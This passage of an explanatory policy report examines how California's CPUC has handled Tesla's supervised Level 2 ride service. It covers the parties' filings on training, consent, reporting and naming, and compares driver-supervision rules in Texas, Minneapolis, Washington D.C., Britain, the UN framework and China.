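The order included questions about whether to limit Level 3 drivers' hours to prevent fatigue and whether companies should report more Level 3 incidents. It included neither question specifically for Level 2, although a Level 2 driver has to watch the road the whole time. Parties could still raise Level 2 drivers' working hours under the seventh question.

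Mason's second list of questions, in January 2026, concentrated on passengers. He asked what carriers should tell riders, when they should seek consent, which service names might mislead, and whether carriers should file a plan for notice and consent. He also asked whether to exempt small companies. The list no longer covered training and insurance. Good answers would help passengers understand the service they were accepting, but would do little to help a bored driver notice a hazard.

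### What the parties want

In its October 2025 filing, Tesla supported compulsory training on Level 2 systems before drivers carry passengers, as long as each company decides what to teach, how and how often. It also supported telling passengers in advance that the software may be on, and said drivers should drive manually if a passenger asks at the start of a ride.

It opposed any restriction on using Level 2 in paid rides, arguing that this would treat hired cars differently from private ones with the same equipment. It also opposed asking passengers for consent before each ride, because SAE's definition of Level 2 lets the driver decide when to switch the system on. But that definition doesn't prevent a regulator from making the driver ask first, just as a surgeon who decides how to operate still needs the patient's consent.

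Since Tesla already accepts that passengers may refuse the software, the disagreement is mostly about who has to raise that option. Waymo wants carriers to do so by getting consent before any trip in a Level 2 vehicle, using a form that lists what the system can do and explains that the driver must monitor it continuously. This would remind passengers who signed up months ago and have forgotten the terms. But someone hurrying to the airport will probably tap "agree" without reading, and even a careful reader could not tell from such a form how often the software makes mistakes or how many of them the driver catches.

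Tesla argued that extra insurance would raise fares without justification, because the proceeding contained no evidence that driver-assistance systems put passengers at greater risk. This argument is reasonable, but it is less convincing because Tesla also opposes the regular reports that might provide such evidence.

Waymo proposed those reports. In its November reply, Tesla (2025) says the proposal would apply the quarterly reporting for autonomous taxis with a safety operator to Level 2 carriers as well. Tesla objected that this would confuse two technologies, discourage carriers from using driver assistance and burden the CPUC with "voluminous data of little value". It added that the CPUC could ask for records of a particular trip and look up serious crashes in the federal file.

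Neither alternative would reveal a pattern of near misses. The CPUC has to know about a trip before it can ask for the records, and the federal rules for Level 2 require reports of only the more serious crashes. But Tesla's argument about the value of the data has some merit, since the existing forms were not designed to measure supervision. Commissioner Matthew Baker, who oversees the proceeding, said in January that he wanted the data most helpful for protecting passengers, without collecting information that doesn't serve that purpose. By that standard, a short report on takeovers and driver attention would be better than a copy of Waymo's forms.

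According to Tesla's summary of Uber's filing, Uber wants rules on how Level 2 carriers describe their cars, so that passengers are not misled into thinking the cars are autonomous. Like Waymo, it favours training and notice. Both companies compete with Tesla and would lose little from limits on the word "robotaxi", so their support is not independent evidence that the rules are needed, though their proposals may still be sensible.

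Lyft wants Level 2 cars to stay outside the autonomous programmes because the Vehicle Code does not class them as autonomous, according to a passage quoted in Tesla's February 2026 filing. Lyft, like Uber, dispatches drivers who own their cars, so it would have to find out which drivers use Level 2 systems before it could report on them. Tesla says San Francisco International Airport also thinks Level 2 vehicles should be allowed to carry passengers.

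In *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (January 2026), the city's transport agency warns about cars without a steering wheel or pedals, because emergency crews have had to move many stalled autonomous cars using the controls inside. The comments don't discuss Level 2 cars, where a supervising driver could move the car for the crews.

### Fifteen months without Level 2 rules

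After hearing from the parties, Baker issued a scoping memo on 14 April 2026 that set out the issues the proceeding would decide and divided them into tracks. The CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner’s Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), from a separate case about children riding in Waymo's cars, quotes one of the issues in Track 1, which concerns rules for carrying unaccompanied minors.

The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal that Baker published in September, covers the rest of Track 1 except the question about minors, which it leaves for a later Track 1 decision. It addresses exemptions from charter-party rules, suspended permits, disclosure of operating areas, airports, and cars built without human controls. The Level 2 questions were therefore not in Track 1, and the proposal sets no date for answering them.

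The commissioners voted 5–0 on 3 December 2026 to adopt the final version, Decision 26-12-001. Teslarati reports changes for airports, permits and disclosure but no rules for Level 2. It also says that Tesla's California service stays outside the new robotaxi rules until the company has autonomous permits. The proposed text kept the rulemaking open, so the CPUC could still return to Level 2.

The delay has some justification. Waymo and Zoox needed decisions on airports and permits, and Baker wants this proceeding to be much shorter than the last one, which took more than a dozen years. But while the CPUC has been deciding what a driverless company must do before serving an airport, a Level 2 service has been carrying passengers at San Jose's airport under rules that don't mention its software.

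Tesla has argued that rules on the names of Level 2 services would exceed the CPUC's authority over autonomous vehicles. Even if that is right, state law also lets the CPUC "supervise and regulate every charter-party carrier", including Tesla. The CPUC may also inspect carriers' records. In February Tesla said it didn't oppose reasonable Level 2 rules if the CPUC considered them separately from this rulemaking. A separate proceeding would avoid the argument about jurisdiction but could take another year or more.

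### "Autopilot", "Full Self-Driving" and "Robotaxi"

In 2022 California's DMV accused Tesla of breaking state advertising law with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which it said misled buyers because cars with those features still needed constant supervision. An administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales.

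Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and said it would not suspend Tesla's licences. Tesla sued the DMV the same month to overturn the finding that the company had broken the law.

Tesla told the CPUC in its November, January and February filings that new rules on names were unnecessary because the DMV could already act against misleading advertisements. Tesla's suit doesn't contradict those filings, since a company can accept that a law exists and deny that it broke it. But in this case the DMV took more than three years to go from accusation to finding, and by then many people had bought cars sold under the disputed names. A taxi passenger decides within a minute or two, so they need accurate information when they book.

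The DMV's case also concerned selling cars, not calling a chauffeured ride a "Robotaxi". Tesla pointed to broader state laws against false advertising, including one with a maximum criminal fine of $2,500. In its January filing, Tesla also argued that the CPUC's separate rules for chartered and autonomous rides make the difference "sufficiently clear to consumers". That is hard to believe, since few passengers know what a charter-party permit is. Tesla's better argument is that it tells California riders in its terms and app that the service uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

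A misleading name could disappoint customers and also make supervision worse. A passenger who thinks the car drives itself may see no harm in talking to the driver, and may not report one who is looking at a phone because they don't know the driver is supposed to be watching the road. Waymo's proposal to ban "driverless", "self-driving" and "robotaxi" from the marketing of Level 2 services would therefore make rides slightly safer, though it would not make an inattentive driver watch the road.

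### Requiring a human, or doing without one

A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation before running autonomous vehicles commercially without a human driver. A company must declare, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and reach a safe stop if the system fails, and it must give emergency services instructions for dealing with them. The requirement took effect in May 2026. The state can use it to stop a dangerous driverless fleet, but not to assess how well a driver supervises a Level 2 taxi.

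In October 2026 the Minneapolis City Council voted to require a human monitor for autonomous vehicles. Washington, D.C. already has a similar rule, but a bill there would remove it. Ride AI's *uber vs waymo fight* reports that the bill would let companies run commercial services without a safety operator and would charge them 15 cents a mile. The city would split the money between public transport and worker retraining.

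Javi Correoso, who leads Uber's US policy team, told a D.C. Council meeting that one robotaxi displaces roughly four human drivers. He also said that robotaxis can't give older or disabled passengers the physical help they sometimes need. If the four-driver figure is right, requiring a human monitor would save many of those jobs, because a car that runs 20 hours a day needs two or three people working eight-hour shifts.

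It would also be expensive. A monitor who earns $20 an hour in a car averaging 25 mph costs 80 cents a mile in wages alone, more than five times the charge proposed in Washington. Some services would close or never open, and passengers would lose rides that may be safer than the alternative.

How much a monitor improves road safety depends on how good the software is. When a new system makes frequent mistakes, a trained person with a wheel and pedals can prevent many crashes. When the software is as good as Waymo's, a monitor can add little, and the Austin crashes suggest that one without a wheel or pedals adds even less. A city mainly concerned about jobs or help for disabled passengers could pay for attendants directly, without claiming that they prevent crashes.

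### Rules about how people supervise

Other countries have gone further in regulating the supervision. Britain lets companies test autonomous vehicles on public roads if a driver or safety operator is ready and able to take control, either in the car or remotely. Its code of practice for trials asks companies to prepare a safety case, train their operators and keep them alert, for example by limiting their hours. The code isn't law, but a company that ignored it would have trouble defending itself after a crash. A taxi service also needs the usual local licences, which is why Uber and Wayve had to deal with Transport for London.

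UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, including Britain and the members of the European Union but not the United States. It requires the car to check whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings, and respond safely if the driver does nothing. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about what the system can do. They must also monitor the system after sale and report safety problems to the authority that approved it.

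The UN rules deal with supervision more directly than California's, because their requirements apply even though the driver remains responsible. But they were written for vehicles, not taxi services. They don't limit how many hours a paid driver may supervise, or require a fleet to find the few drivers who cause most of the warnings. The exemptions Tesla has requested in Europe, described earlier, would also relax some checks on drivers.

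China has become stricter about how carmakers name driver-assistance systems and monitor drivers. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do. In September it published a draft compulsory standard for Level 2 systems, which includes tests of the software and of driver monitoring and would apply to new models from 2027. Tesla's software has a more modest name in China, "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Teslarati, which also reports that the software's partial approval there still requires hands on the wheel.

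A national standard of this kind could improve every taxi that uses an approved system, including those owned by individual drivers. It is less useful for finding out whether a particular company's drivers are tired or badly trained, because that requires a regulator to examine the service as well as the car.

### Regulating by use instead of legal duty

California requires the least of Tesla's service, even though it relies the most on its drivers' attention. Waymo must explain how it will protect passengers when nobody is driving. Tesla can say that its driver is responsible, and in October it called the driver "the primary safeguard". The CPUC does not routinely check how well Tesla's drivers perform that role.

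One argument for this arrangement is that ordinary taxi drivers are also responsible for watching the road, and their employers don't have to report how often they check the mirrors. A supervising driver can overrule bad software at any time, which a passenger in a driverless car can't do. And because millions of cars have some kind of Level 2 system, a regulator that required a report whenever an Uber driver switched on lane centring would receive a great many reports and learn little from them.

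But the comparison with an ordinary taxi assumes that supervising is as easy as driving, and the Swedish track experiment is a strong reason to doubt that. The legal duty also stays the same when a company doubles its shift lengths or installs software that fails in new ways, though either change could put passengers at greater risk.

Moving Tesla into the autonomous programmes would not by itself solve the problem. A fleet of 500 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover the DMV's minimum of 50,000 test miles in a single day. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 50,000 miles on average, as in the earlier example, there is a 37% chance that it will make none during the test, so a company could meet the minimum without its supervisors ever facing one.

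No private owner could drive the ten million miles needed to measure c in that example, but once the service is running, 500 taxis would cover them in 200 days. The CPUC could require large fleets to record every takeover, replay a random sample using Waymo's simulation method, and report the results alongside collisions that the driver failed to prevent. It could also ask for warning rates by hour of shift.

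The rule could apply to any company above a certain fleet size that carries passengers with software steering for most of its miles. It would cover Tesla, unless Tesla's drivers do most of the driving, but not a limousine company whose drivers occasionally use lane centring. Mason's question about exempting small carriers shows that the CPUC has already considered a similar threshold, though only for passenger notices.

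Rules are harder to apply to ride-hailing drivers who own their cars. Each drives too few miles to produce useful statistics, and Uber may not know when the software is on. The CPUC could start by requiring drivers to declare that they use such a system and complete training on it, and by requiring the ride-hailing company to count their hours. If carmakers shared data with the driver's permission, the company could also compare crashes with the software on and off.

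A rule requiring companies to report takeovers could make rides more dangerous if the CPUC ranked companies by the number, because managers might tell drivers to intervene less to improve their figures. The CPUC could reduce this risk by never penalising a company for takeovers alone, and by checking video of trips without takeovers for software mistakes that the driver missed.
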